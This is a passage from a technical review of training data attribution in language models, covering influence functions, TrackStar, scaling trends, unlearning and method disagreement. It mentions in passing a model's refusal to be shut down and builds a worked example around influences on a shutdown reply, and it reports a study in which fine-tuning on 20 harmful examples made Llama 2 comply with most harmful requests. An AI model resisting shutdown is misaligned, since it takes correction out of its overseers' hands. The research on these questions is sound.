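A passage can score well on the tail-patch test without mentioning the fact, as long as it makes the answer more likely. For the query that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage is about a professor also called Alemayehu. The name alone makes an Ethiopian city a better guess. For the query that the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was a native Dutch speaker, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage is about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw, and supports only the general pattern that places are named after people. Other passages are noise, such as a gaming podcast for the query that Cadillac began in Detroit.

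Of all TrackStar's top-ten passages from C4, 62 percent contain at least part of the answer's name. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than the sentences that T-REx marks as stating the fact did. Some of this advantage may come from the test itself. A small training step on a passage changes the query's log-probability by roughly the step size times a product of the passage's and the query's gradients. TrackStar ranks passages by a similar product, whereas BM25 doesn't use gradients.

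*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) later compared tail-patch scores with a retraining-based test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The two tests agreed closely across several gradient methods, but the one method that compared the model's internal states instead of gradients was furthest from the trend. The tail-patch test is therefore more trustworthy for ranking gradient methods against each other than for ranking them against BM25.

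Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found the opposite order in a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. A training step on BM25's top passage changed the probability of a sentence by an average of 159.1 percent of its original value, compared with 3.9 percent for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6 percent for a random passage. But this version of the test counted falls in probability as well as rises, the model had written the sentences itself, and the researchers left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that depends on the queries. Any of these could explain the different order, so the result does not establish that small models respond to shared words and large ones to something else.

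### What changes with model size and training

To compare the three model sizes, Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on checkpoints from throughout training and measured the MRR at each one. It rose with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They plot these results as curves and print only one of the values, 0.365 for the finished 8-billion-parameter model, so it is hard to state precisely how large the gain was at each step.

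In their ICLR 2025 slides, Chang and colleagues conclude that larger and longer-trained models rely more on training examples that imply individual facts. This goes a little further than their experiment, because they searched all of C4 only with the largest model. To compare sizes, they used the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which state each fact. The models didn't train on this set, although some of the same text may appear in C4. The curves therefore show which sentences would teach a model the fact if it trained on them now, but are only indirect evidence of which passages did teach it.

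The trend could also reflect a method that works better on larger models. If the gradients of a small model are noisier, TrackStar will miss more of the relevant sentences, whatever that model learned from. Two details make this less likely to be the whole explanation:

- Compression should hurt the largest model most. Scores for the two smaller models had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 dimensions, while those for the 8-billion-parameter model were still rising. In Li and colleagues' experiments, TrackStar's correlation with retraining results went from 0.13 to 0.26 when they stored 16 times as many numbers per passage.
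- The larger model knows more of the answers, but that doesn't raise its score. Within the 8-billion-parameter model, the MRR was 0.358 for facts it got right and 0.379 for facts it got wrong. Chang and colleagues suggest that a known fact leaves only a weak gradient.

Neither detail shows that TrackStar is equally accurate at every size. *Bergson* reports a rank correlation of only 0.184 between TrackStar's predictions and the results of retraining a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC. No one has run such a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, which would require many pretraining runs. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports fewer answers among the top documents at 35 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but the questions for the larger model were more obscure.

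A more direct check would be to run the tail-patch test on the marked sentences at all three model sizes. If larger models learn more from statements of a fact, the gap between those sentences and TrackStar's choices should narrow as models grow. Chang and colleagues report that comparison only for the largest model, where the gap is still wide (+0.52 percent for the marked sentences against +0.90 percent for TrackStar's choices).

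Larger models can store more individual facts, which plausibly explains the trend. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall rises in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), accuracy for the Pythia models rose from 13 percent at 160 million parameters to 53 percent at 12 billion, and larger models also tended to give more weight to what they had memorized. A model that cannot store a rare fact can still learn that people called Alemayehu are often Ethiopian, so passages about the name will influence it more than a sentence about the runner.

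The 8-billion-parameter model still shows this kind of fallback. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, nearly 40 percent of its top passages state the fact. For rarer facts, more of the top passages match only part of a name. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers, only 7.1 percent of the top passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were actually acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian.

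### The proposition as the shared abstraction

Grosse and colleagues found that larger models move from shared words to shared themes, and Chang and colleagues found that they move toward explicit statements. The two results are compatible if the relevant abstraction depends on the query. A refusal to be shut down has a motive and a situation in common with a story about a man dying of thirst. A fact has no such theme. What two texts can share, beyond their words, is the proposition that Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris. A larger model could then rely less on wording and, for the same reason, more on passages that assert the fact. (The inflation query of 2023 fits this only loosely, since the documents shown for it stated the answer at both sizes.)

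This is an interpretation, and neither study tested it. The best independent support comes from *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024), which correlated the probabilities given by Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters with how often related phrases from a question and its answer occur together in the pretraining corpus. As models grew, the correlation became stronger only for trivia questions. For translation and reasoning, the larger models' outputs followed the counts less closely. The effect of scale therefore seems to depend on the task, though a correlation with frequency is not a measure of influence. Chang and colleagues' arithmetic results also fit this interpretation. For simple sums, TrackStar's top passages generally contained other arithmetic, although the model got only 9.7 percent of the sums right.

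The main difficulty is that MRR could rise because larger models match words better, rather than because they match propositions. A model that became better at matching two rare names would rank more statements of the fact near the top, and BM25 reaches an MRR of 0.592 on the same sentences by counting words. Wording still makes some difference at 8 billion parameters. When the researchers rephrased the prompts so that the subject no longer came first, as in "The birthplace of ... is", TrackStar's MRR fell from 0.365 to 0.299, while BM25's hardly changed.

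Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing two groups of sentences. The first group would contain both names without stating the fact, and the second would state the fact in other words, for example with a nickname or in another language. If the first group gained as much influence with model size as the second, the interpretation would be wrong. The marked sentences in T-REx are poorly suited to this test because Chang and colleagues left out those that refer to a person only as "she" or "he". In those sentences, a model would have to recognize the fact without the name.

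## Social and scientific reasoning traced to regions of an open corpus

Rankings of single documents are noisy, as when the lunar eclipse page came first for a math question. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore studied groups of documents instead. They divided a training corpus into 576 groups and estimated which groups support which abilities.

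The researchers used OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose public training corpus, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion unique documents. WebOrganizer, a set of automatic classifiers, assigns each web page one of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or academic writing. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each combination of topic and format, or all of them where there were fewer, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

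They chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that cross social with scientific content, and reasoning with knowledge:

| | Social | Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 38,000 questions about everyday situations. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to choose the reason, which is to make sure no one else can hear. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and the two MMLU sets consist of exam questions. The line between reasoning and knowledge is rough, since many science exam questions also require some reasoning.

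### Averaging over a group

The researchers scored documents with TrackStar, taking the document gradients from the pretrained model and the question gradients from its instruction-tuned version. If $s(d,q)$ is the score of document $d$ for question $q$ with its correct answer, the influence of a group $G$ on a benchmark with questions $Q_b$ is

$$I_b(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{d\in G}\;\frac{1}{|Q_b|}\sum_{q\in Q_b}s(d,q)$$

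Because $s$ is a dot product, they could average the question gradients first and score each document only once per benchmark. They then standardized the results so that each benchmark's 576 group scores $z_b(G)$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a typical document in a group has a true influence of 0.03, and that each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single score is then too noisy to detect the influence. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces the error to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, which is small enough to detect it. The smallest group, documentation about social life, has 436 documents, so its average would have an error of about 0.05, and the same influence would be undetectable.

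Averaging removes only errors that are independent of each other. If thousands of pages in a group share a template, for example, their scores may all be wrong in the same direction, and the average will be wrong too.

A group average also leaves out differences between documents that a ranking can show. A group with an average near zero may contain documents that help a lot and others that hurt just as much. The result is also averaged over all the questions in a benchmark, so it cannot explain any particular answer, but it can help a developer see which kinds of text tend to support an ability.

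The average also describes a typical document in the group, not the group's total contribution to training. Dolma 3 has about 44 million academic documents on science and technology but only about 34,000 customer-support documents on literature. For the two groups to contribute equally, the average literature document would need about 1,300 times as much influence as the average scientific one.

### How the four benchmarks compare

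For MMLU Social Sciences, MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge, the most helpful format was documentation, which includes technical manuals and source code. Its average score was between 1.97 and 2.40. For SocialIQA, documentation averaged 0.44, and customer support scored highest, at 1.07. Positive influence on SocialIQA was generally spread more evenly over topics and formats. Texts about literature and social life had a positive average influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other three benchmarks.

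To compare whole profiles, the researchers correlated the 576 scores of each pair of benchmarks:

$$r=\frac{1}{576}\sum_G z_b(G)\,z_c(G)$$

On their project page, Matlin and colleagues give SocialIQA's correlations with the other three benchmarks as 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22. In the paper's first version, from June 2026, the text gives the correlations among those three benchmarks as 0.76 to 0.86, but two captions give 0.53 to 0.86. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the companion page to the August version, keeps the range of 0.76 to 0.86 and lowers SocialIQA's highest correlation to 0.21.

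The lower range may not be a misprint. The first version also reports that the average correlation among the other three exceeds SocialIQA's average correlation with them by 0.52. That puts the average among the three at about 0.64, which is impossible if none of their correlations with each other is below 0.76. SocialIQA is the outlier either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A single group also has a large effect on these figures. Literature in the customer-support format has a score of 16.00 for SocialIQA. The squares of all 576 scores add up to 576, and this group contributes 256 of that, or 44 percent. Its scores for the other benchmarks are negative, so it pulls every correlation with SocialIQA down. The published scores are enough to calculate what the correlations would be without it:

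| Benchmark | Score of the group | Correlation with SocialIQA | Correlation without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

SocialIQA still has a different profile without this group, but the difference is much smaller.

The same group accounts for most of the apparent importance of literature. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and scientific content are split more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge. For the reasoning pair, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, the largest topic gap is 0.91, for literature. For the knowledge pair, the two MMLU sets, it is 0.63, for software development. A topic's score is an average over 24 formats, so the customer-support group alone adds $(16.00+1.92)/24\approx0.75$ to the literature gap. Averaged over the other 23 formats, the literature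 gap is about 0.17. The largest gap for the reasoning pair is then 0.67, for travel, which is hardly larger than the knowledge pair's 0.63.

The result for social life is more certain than the one for literature. SocialIQA's score for social life is 0.59 above the average of the other three, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 0.85. The interval for literature runs from 0.01 to 2.94.

### What the group labels mean

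Matlin and colleagues describe the "literature in customer-support format" documents as short question-and-answer texts from book clubs. This is hard to guess from the label, since WebOrganizer defines customer support as troubleshooting guides for a general audience, and its literature topic also covers linguistics and philosophy. The documents average 245 words and have nearly three times as many second-person pronouns as the corpus as a whole. They could help with SocialIQA because they discuss why characters act as they do, or because they share the benchmark's short question-and-answer format. The label and the word counts fit both explanations.

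Many of the other helpful groups have no obvious connection to social situations. The second most helpful group for SocialIQA is industrial documentation, which ranks first for the other three benchmarks. Half of SocialIQA's top 20 groups are documentation, legal notices and similar texts, which may help with almost any benchmark.

The researchers scored further tests of social and moral understanding. Across these tests and the two social benchmarks, the groups that helped most consistently were mainly documentation, legal notices, structured data and academic writing. Several of those groups also helped with ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM. The unusual profile may therefore be specific to SocialIQA rather than typical of social reasoning.

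### The unlearning test

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by making the model forget documents and measuring the effect on its accuracy. Their method, called NGDiff, trains a small set of added weights with the update

$$g=\frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert}-\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert}$$

where the two gradients come from documents to keep and documents to forget. A step against $g$ lowers the loss on the first set and raises it on the second. Training normally stops when the forgotten documents are as hard for the model to predict as shuffled versions of them were at the start.

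For each of the 24 topics, the researchers compared forgetting the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark with forgetting random documents from the same topic. They repeated each comparison with three random seeds. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the influential documents, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Extra loss | 95 percent interval |
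|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3 | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA. It is weak for MMLU STEM, where it is significant when the researchers count all 72 pairs separately but not when they average the seeds for each topic. MMLU Social Sciences shows no significant effect, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the targeted ones. According to the first version, the random sets were the same size as the targeted ones. HCAI-Lab gives the size of the random sets as 1,000 documents, which makes the SocialIQA result stronger if forgetting more documents normally does more damage.

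This test compares documents within a topic, so it supports the ranking of individual documents more than the map of groups. The researchers had analyzed groups because individual scores are very noisy, but the 200 highest scores in a topic evidently still contain useful information about SocialIQA.

Direct evidence for the map is mixed. If the map is right, forgetting text from a benchmark's highest-scoring topic should damage that benchmark much more than the others. Forgetting influential documents from literature, the top topic for SocialIQA, did 8.6 times as much damage to SocialIQA as to the other benchmarks on average. But the ratio was 11.6 for random literature documents and 14.4 for the most influential documents from the whole corpus, so choosing influential documents only from the top topic did not help. For the two MMLU sets, the top topic was industrial text, and forgetting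 it damaged the other benchmarks far more than the intended one. The SocialIQA result improved when the researchers tried three topics and kept the one with the most selective effect.

Making a model forget texts can also reveal a connection that influence scores don't show. When the model forgot texts about social life, its accuracy on questions about hints, faux pas and people's hidden motives fell by about 12 percentage points. Forgetting scientific texts barely changed it. Yet social life had only a middling influence score for these questions, and across all topics, influence scores had almost no correlation with how much accuracy fell after forgetting.

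The August version adds two open models, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline, each with 7 billion parameters and its own corpus. Matlin and colleagues report that unlearning also has a selective effect in both, but that the map of helpful groups differs by corpus. So book-club texts are prominent in the results for OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, but they are not a general source of social reasoning. Ai2, which developed OLMo 3, also warns against treating the results as advice to add more literature.

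### Literature early in training, science later

The map of Dolma 3 comes from a finished model, but the texts that matter most may change during training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied this without choosing a benchmark. They measured how far each training example moved the model toward its own final weights $\theta^*$. If an update $\Delta_t$ changes the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, its contribution is the reduction in squared distance:

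$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model with two weights still has to move by (3, 4), a squared distance of 25. An update of (0.3, 0.4) points straight at the goal and contributes $2\cdot2.5-0.25=4.75$. An update of (0.4, −0.3) is just as large but contributes −0.25, because it is at a right angle to the direction of the goal.

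Nishida and colleagues split these contributions among the examples in each batch. They applied the measure to 18 training runs, one for each of six Pythia model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 repeated runs (PolyPythia) with different starting weights or data orders. Each run has 154 checkpoints. At each stage, they took 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas and examined the highest and lowest 5 percent.

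In the first half of training, texts on computers and science made up a large share of the lowest contributors. Later, their share of this group fell and books and literature became more common in it, while scientific and technical texts became more common among the highest contributors. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and repeated runs, except in one run already known to have gone wrong. Several of the changes were earlier and less pronounced in larger models.

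The measure has some support as an approximation. The researchers retrained the smallest model over three short stretches and compared the estimates with exact contributions. The correlation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the estimates are least reliable when literature seems to matter most. The researchers also split up the updates as if the models had used plain gradient descent, although Pythia's optimizer carries information over from earlier batches.

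A larger limitation is that moving toward the final weights differs from learning an ability. When the researchers instead measured how much each example helped with held-out text from one subject, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. Early in training, the most helpful examples mostly came from the same subject as the held-out text. The Pythia result therefore doesn't explain why literature scored highly for SocialIQA, and it concerns a different corpus.

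A map of influence made at the end of training may be incomplete. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and they confirmed this in a toy model. A group with a negative score in the finished OLMo 3 could therefore have helped the model earlier, when it was learning something that later abilities depend on.

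## Tests of whether the growth in abstraction is real

The shift from shared words to shared themes could be a property of the models. It could also come from the estimator, if influence scores behave differently at different model sizes, or from the choice of which examples to publish. The obvious check is to repeat the comparison on open models, whose weights and training data anyone can examine. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full replication on Pythia, OLMo or any other open model family, although the software exists.

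A few studies address parts of this question. *Bergson* reports run times for its library on Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, but does not compare which documents ranked highest. Nishida and colleagues compared six Pythia sizes and found that the subject areas that dominated the highest contributors varied with size. Their measure does not use a query, however, so it cannot show whether a document shares words or a theme with one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related method to single tokens in Pythia-2.8B and finds the strongest links between translations, alternate spellings and synonyms. Matching by meaning therefore occurs in an open model of moderate size, but results from one size cannot show whether it increases as models grow.

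*From Reweighting to Rewriting* gives the clearest figures on how rankings change with size. Two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, shared 41.5 percent of their top-ranked training examples and 49.5 percent of their bottom-ranked ones. The bottom-ranked set of a model from another family shared 15.2 percent of its examples with the top-ranked set of the smaller OLMo 2 model. These figures don't show whether the examples that only the larger model ranks highly are more abstract.

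### Grammatical patterns with known sources

When researchers print a highly ranked document, readers have to judge whether it is relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this by choosing grammatical patterns whose sources they could identify in advance. They removed the sentences containing a pattern from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

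Each test item pairs a correct sentence $s^+$ with an incorrect one $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked each training sentence $z$ by the difference between its influence on the two:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-)$$

Most of the influence from words common to both sentences should cancel out. The table shows the results for K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods tested. The last two columns cover only retrieved sentences that contain the pattern and give the percentage that use the same word or item as the test sentence.

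| Pattern | Correct example | Top ten with the pattern (%), 5.6 billion tokens | Same item (%), 68 million tokens | Same item (%), 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30.3 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | 50.9 | 69.5 | 79.0 |
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 85.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Question word with its noun | Which girls ran? | 50.4 | 92.1 | 98.7 |

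"Scale" in this study mainly means the amount of training data. The models trained on 68 million, 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens all have about 125 million parameters. Only the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens is larger, at 356 million parameters, so the last step increases both training data and model size. Even that model is less than half the size of the smallest one in the 2023 study.

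Reflexive pronouns come closest to the 2023 trend. With more training data, fewer of the top sentences contained a reflexive and more contained a related structure, such as "the boy hurt his knee". BM25, a word search, filled all ten top positions with sentences containing reflexives, so the influence rankings reflected something other than the shared word. For "there" with a quantifier, Sindlinger and colleagues expect the top sentences to stay more consistent as scale grows, and the share of top sentences with the pattern did change only modestly.

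The result for reflexives has a weak starting point. With 68 million tokens, the full model got 58.1 percent of the items right, and the filtered model got 61.7 percent. The full model alone was right on 276 items and the filtered model alone on 312, so many of the 276 items that the researchers traced may have been lucky guesses. With 1.3 billion tokens, the full model alone was right on 499 items and the filtered model alone on 57. The apparent growth in abstraction could therefore partly reflect the difference between a model that hasn't learned the rule and one that has.

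The last two columns of the table do not show a general move away from shared words either. The use of the same item fell slightly for reflexives and for "there", but rose for the other two patterns. (For reflexives, the subtraction itself favors sentences with the exact pronoun.)

The results depended heavily on the method. For question words, the share of top sentences with the pattern was 50.4 percent with K-FAC, 37.1 percent with plain gradient similarity and 15.4 percent with TrackStar. Without the subtraction, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, as in the 2023 study, worked about as well for "there" and for question words, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. An ordinary ranking can therefore find the relevant sentences for some patterns and miss them for others in the same model.

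In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22 percent of the top sentences for factual queries had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. An estimator can make a model look more dependent on shared words than it is. The study used a single random seed throughout.

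### How small and large models respond to the same change of data

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, report a result that seems to contradict the trend. They assembled ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data selection methods, and trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each. They measured every model's loss on six test sets.

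Training sets that gave the largest model a low loss generally did the same for the small models, even those with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 175 times less computation. This was true even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The main exceptions were two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the smallest models' results matched the largest model's less closely.

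Both findings can be true, because a training set's effect is the combined effect of many documents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer is choosing between a set of robot stories and a set of court rulings, and wants to know how each affects the shutdown reply. For simplicity, suppose also that influence scores can be added:

| Set and document | Influence in small model | Influence in large model |
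|---|---|---|
| Stories: a robot repair manual in verse, with the phrase "continue existing" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Stories: a robot pleads for its life, without the phrase | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Rulings: a company merger, with the phrase | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rulings: a patient's life support, without the phrase | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Total for stories | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for rulings | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The stories help both models twice as much as the rulings do, so a test on the small model would correctly predict which set is better for the large one. But the two models share none of their top two documents. The small model's top documents have a phrase in common with the reply, while the large model's have the same theme.

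This works because texts with the right words and texts with the right theme often come from the same sources. The two claims conflict when a change to the data separates words from theme. If the developer removed only the two documents with the phrase, the small model would lose all 0.9 nats of influence and the large one only 0.2. That difference should not appear if small models predict the effects of any change in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test such a change, since their ten training sets differ in vocabulary, subject and style at once.

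Tests that used small models to score individual training examples came closer to conflicting with the growth in abstraction. In image recognition, scores from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behavior almost as well as the large network's own scores did. When the networks were retrained on random subsets of the data, the small network's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.21 for the large network's scores. The most helpful and most harmful images also generally overlapped across sizes. But a correlation of about 0.2 leaves much of the behavior unexplained, and because images have no wording, these results can't show whether influence shifts from wording to theme as models grow.

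One experiment with language models used scores from models of different sizes to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter model. All the chosen datasets were much better than random data, but the benefit began to fall once the scoring model used only about a quarter as much computation as the final model. Individual scores therefore seem to transfer less well between model sizes for language than for images.

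*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to score documents for their influence on toxic output. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent, because the scores reflected isolated odd tokens in harmless text and shared function words as well as toxic passages. After the researchers corrected for the first two and penalized the remaining tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues, although toxicity is often recognizable from particular words, so small and large models could be expected to agree on it.

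The two lines of research also cover different model sizes. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained has 760 million parameters, and the smallest in the 2023 study has 810 million. So small models could predict each other's responses well even if the most influential documents become more abstract between 1 billion and 50 billion parameters.

### Harmful examples that influence functions missed

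A different set of doubts concerns the scores themselves. Li and colleagues tested them on two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, using a small set of added weights. Even with 230 harmless examples in the mixture, Llama 2 went from complying with 0.24 percent of harmful requests to complying with 90.48 percent. The harmful examples clearly caused the change, since harmless examples alone had almost no effect. The table shows how often each method picked out a harmful example as the most influential one for a harmful reply by Llama 2:

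| Harmful examples in the data | LiSSA (%) | DataInf (%) | Similarity of internal states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 80 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 250 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

LiSSA and DataInf both approximate influence functions. For one reply about insider trading, DataInf ranked a list of ways to recycle paper as the most influential example. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in estimating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence as a change in parameters.

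In the last row, a random choice would be right 8 percent of the time. LiSSA was right only 0.3 percent of the time. Noise cannot explain this, so something pushed the harmful examples down the ranking. For Mistral the figure was 21.2 percent, which is better than chance but still poor.

Defenders of influence functions can reasonably reply that the scores estimate how a finished model would respond to a small change in an example's weight, as Bae and colleagues showed. Twenty harmful examples can together transform a model that then has little left to learn from another copy of any one of them, so their scores could be low and still be correct. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC or pretraining, and they assumed that the most influential example must belong to the same category as the query.

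But the reply also limits what the 2023 trend can show. If a document can score low and still have caused a behavior, a list of top documents shows what a finished model is sensitive to, and may leave out what taught it. It is then still fair to say that larger models respond more to texts that share a theme, but the claim that they learned their replies from such texts needs further evidence.

### Random seeds

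Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, as is the order of the data, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define the effect of a document over many runs. If $m(D)$ is the result of a training run on corpus $D$, such as the log-probability of a reply, the average effect of document $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[m(D)] - \mathbb{E}[m(D\setminus z)]$$

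Measuring this for a single document takes a very large number of runs. Suppose a document adds 0.1 nats to a reply's log-probability, which varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 nat. With $n$ runs for each version of the corpus, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ nats. With one run of each, that is about 1.4 nats, 14 times the effect. For the effect to be twice the standard error, $n$ must be 800.

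Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but valid, and that a poor match with single retraining runs does not discredit influence functions. They also offer a new justification for the influence function formula, based on unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how training settles into a minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a component in the flat directions of the loss. In a small regression task, the two methods' results reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

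Large language models stop training well before that point, and the difference may be considerable for them. In the GPT-2 retraining test where EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.26, *Bergson* reports 0.98 for MAGIC, an exact form of unrolled differentiation, and 0.39 for SOURCE, which approximates it from a few checkpoints. *Bergson* suggests using unrolled differentiation when the precise order of the influential examples matters. It matters when comparing top documents, but MAGIC needs access to the whole training run.

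Document rankings vary much less with the software than with the method. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that two independent implementations of the same estimator agreed on an average of 46.7 of the top 50 documents for a query, so rankings are repeatable when the model stays the same.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the abstraction of the top documents varies between models of the same size trained with different seeds. Grosse and colleagues had one training run for each of four sizes, and every published comparison across sizes uses those four runs. If one run happened to favor documents that share words with the query, it would do so for all of its queries. The comparisons also cover only a few queries, whereas chance alone would be unlikely to push dozens in the same direction.

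### Disagreement between methods

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples. Each uses gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model that compares texts by meaning, or only shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, then ranked 1,000 random documents for each combination.

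Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from models that compare meaning. This held across model families and sizes.

That stability is mild evidence against the 2023 trend between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. If a larger model's gradients depend less on words and more on meaning, its gradient rankings should move away from word matching and toward the meaning-based rankings. Schoenegger and Roth did not test for this movement, but a large one should have disturbed the pattern, and they found that the choice of base model had only a minor effect. The evidence is mild because they used fine-tuning data, and because we can learn little about the few top-ranked documents from a correlation over 1,000 random ones. When they read the closest matches for some OLMo 3 models, those from gradients often resembled the test example in structure or type of answer but had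 few words in common with it.

Even among gradient methods, the curvature correction greatly changed the document rankings. The average rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected scores was negligible, yet the researchers could use one set of scores to predict which of two documents would rank higher in the other set. The prediction uses a separate weight for each query. Because that weight can be negative, a reversed ranking would count as agreement, so some of the corrected rankings may have been close to the reverse of the uncorrected ones.

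Part of the answer is again that gradient methods address a local question. Only they are meant to estimate how a model responds to a change in training, so their scores need not agree with a measure of how similar two texts look. In the 2023 check on a model with 810 million parameters, the corrected scores matched the local response better than the uncorrected ones did.

That defense doesn't cover every shortcut used at scale. Grosse and colleagues compressed each query's gradient to rank 32 and reported negligible error. Sindlinger and colleagues compared this shortcut with two others that compress gradients by random projection. The two projection schemes had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.75 with the rank-32 scheme. The test used just 16 queries for each grammatical pattern, and the projections could be the source of the error. The rank-32 scheme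 was also at most 6 percentage points worse than the best alternative at finding relevant sentences. Still, the exact order of documents evidently depends on the compression scheme, which should make no difference.

### Shared words inside current models

Influence requires similar activations, so it matters whether large models still produce similar activations for texts that merely share words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. An invented example is the original "a black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase "a white cat flees from a black dog" and the distractor "a white dog chases a black cat". A layer passes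 if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

Failures occurred at every depth, though less often in the upper layers. Instruction-tuned models did no better than pretrained ones up to about the middle of the network, but improved faster in the layers above it. Rizwan and colleagues infer that pretraining creates the dependence on shared words and that later training reduces but does not remove it.

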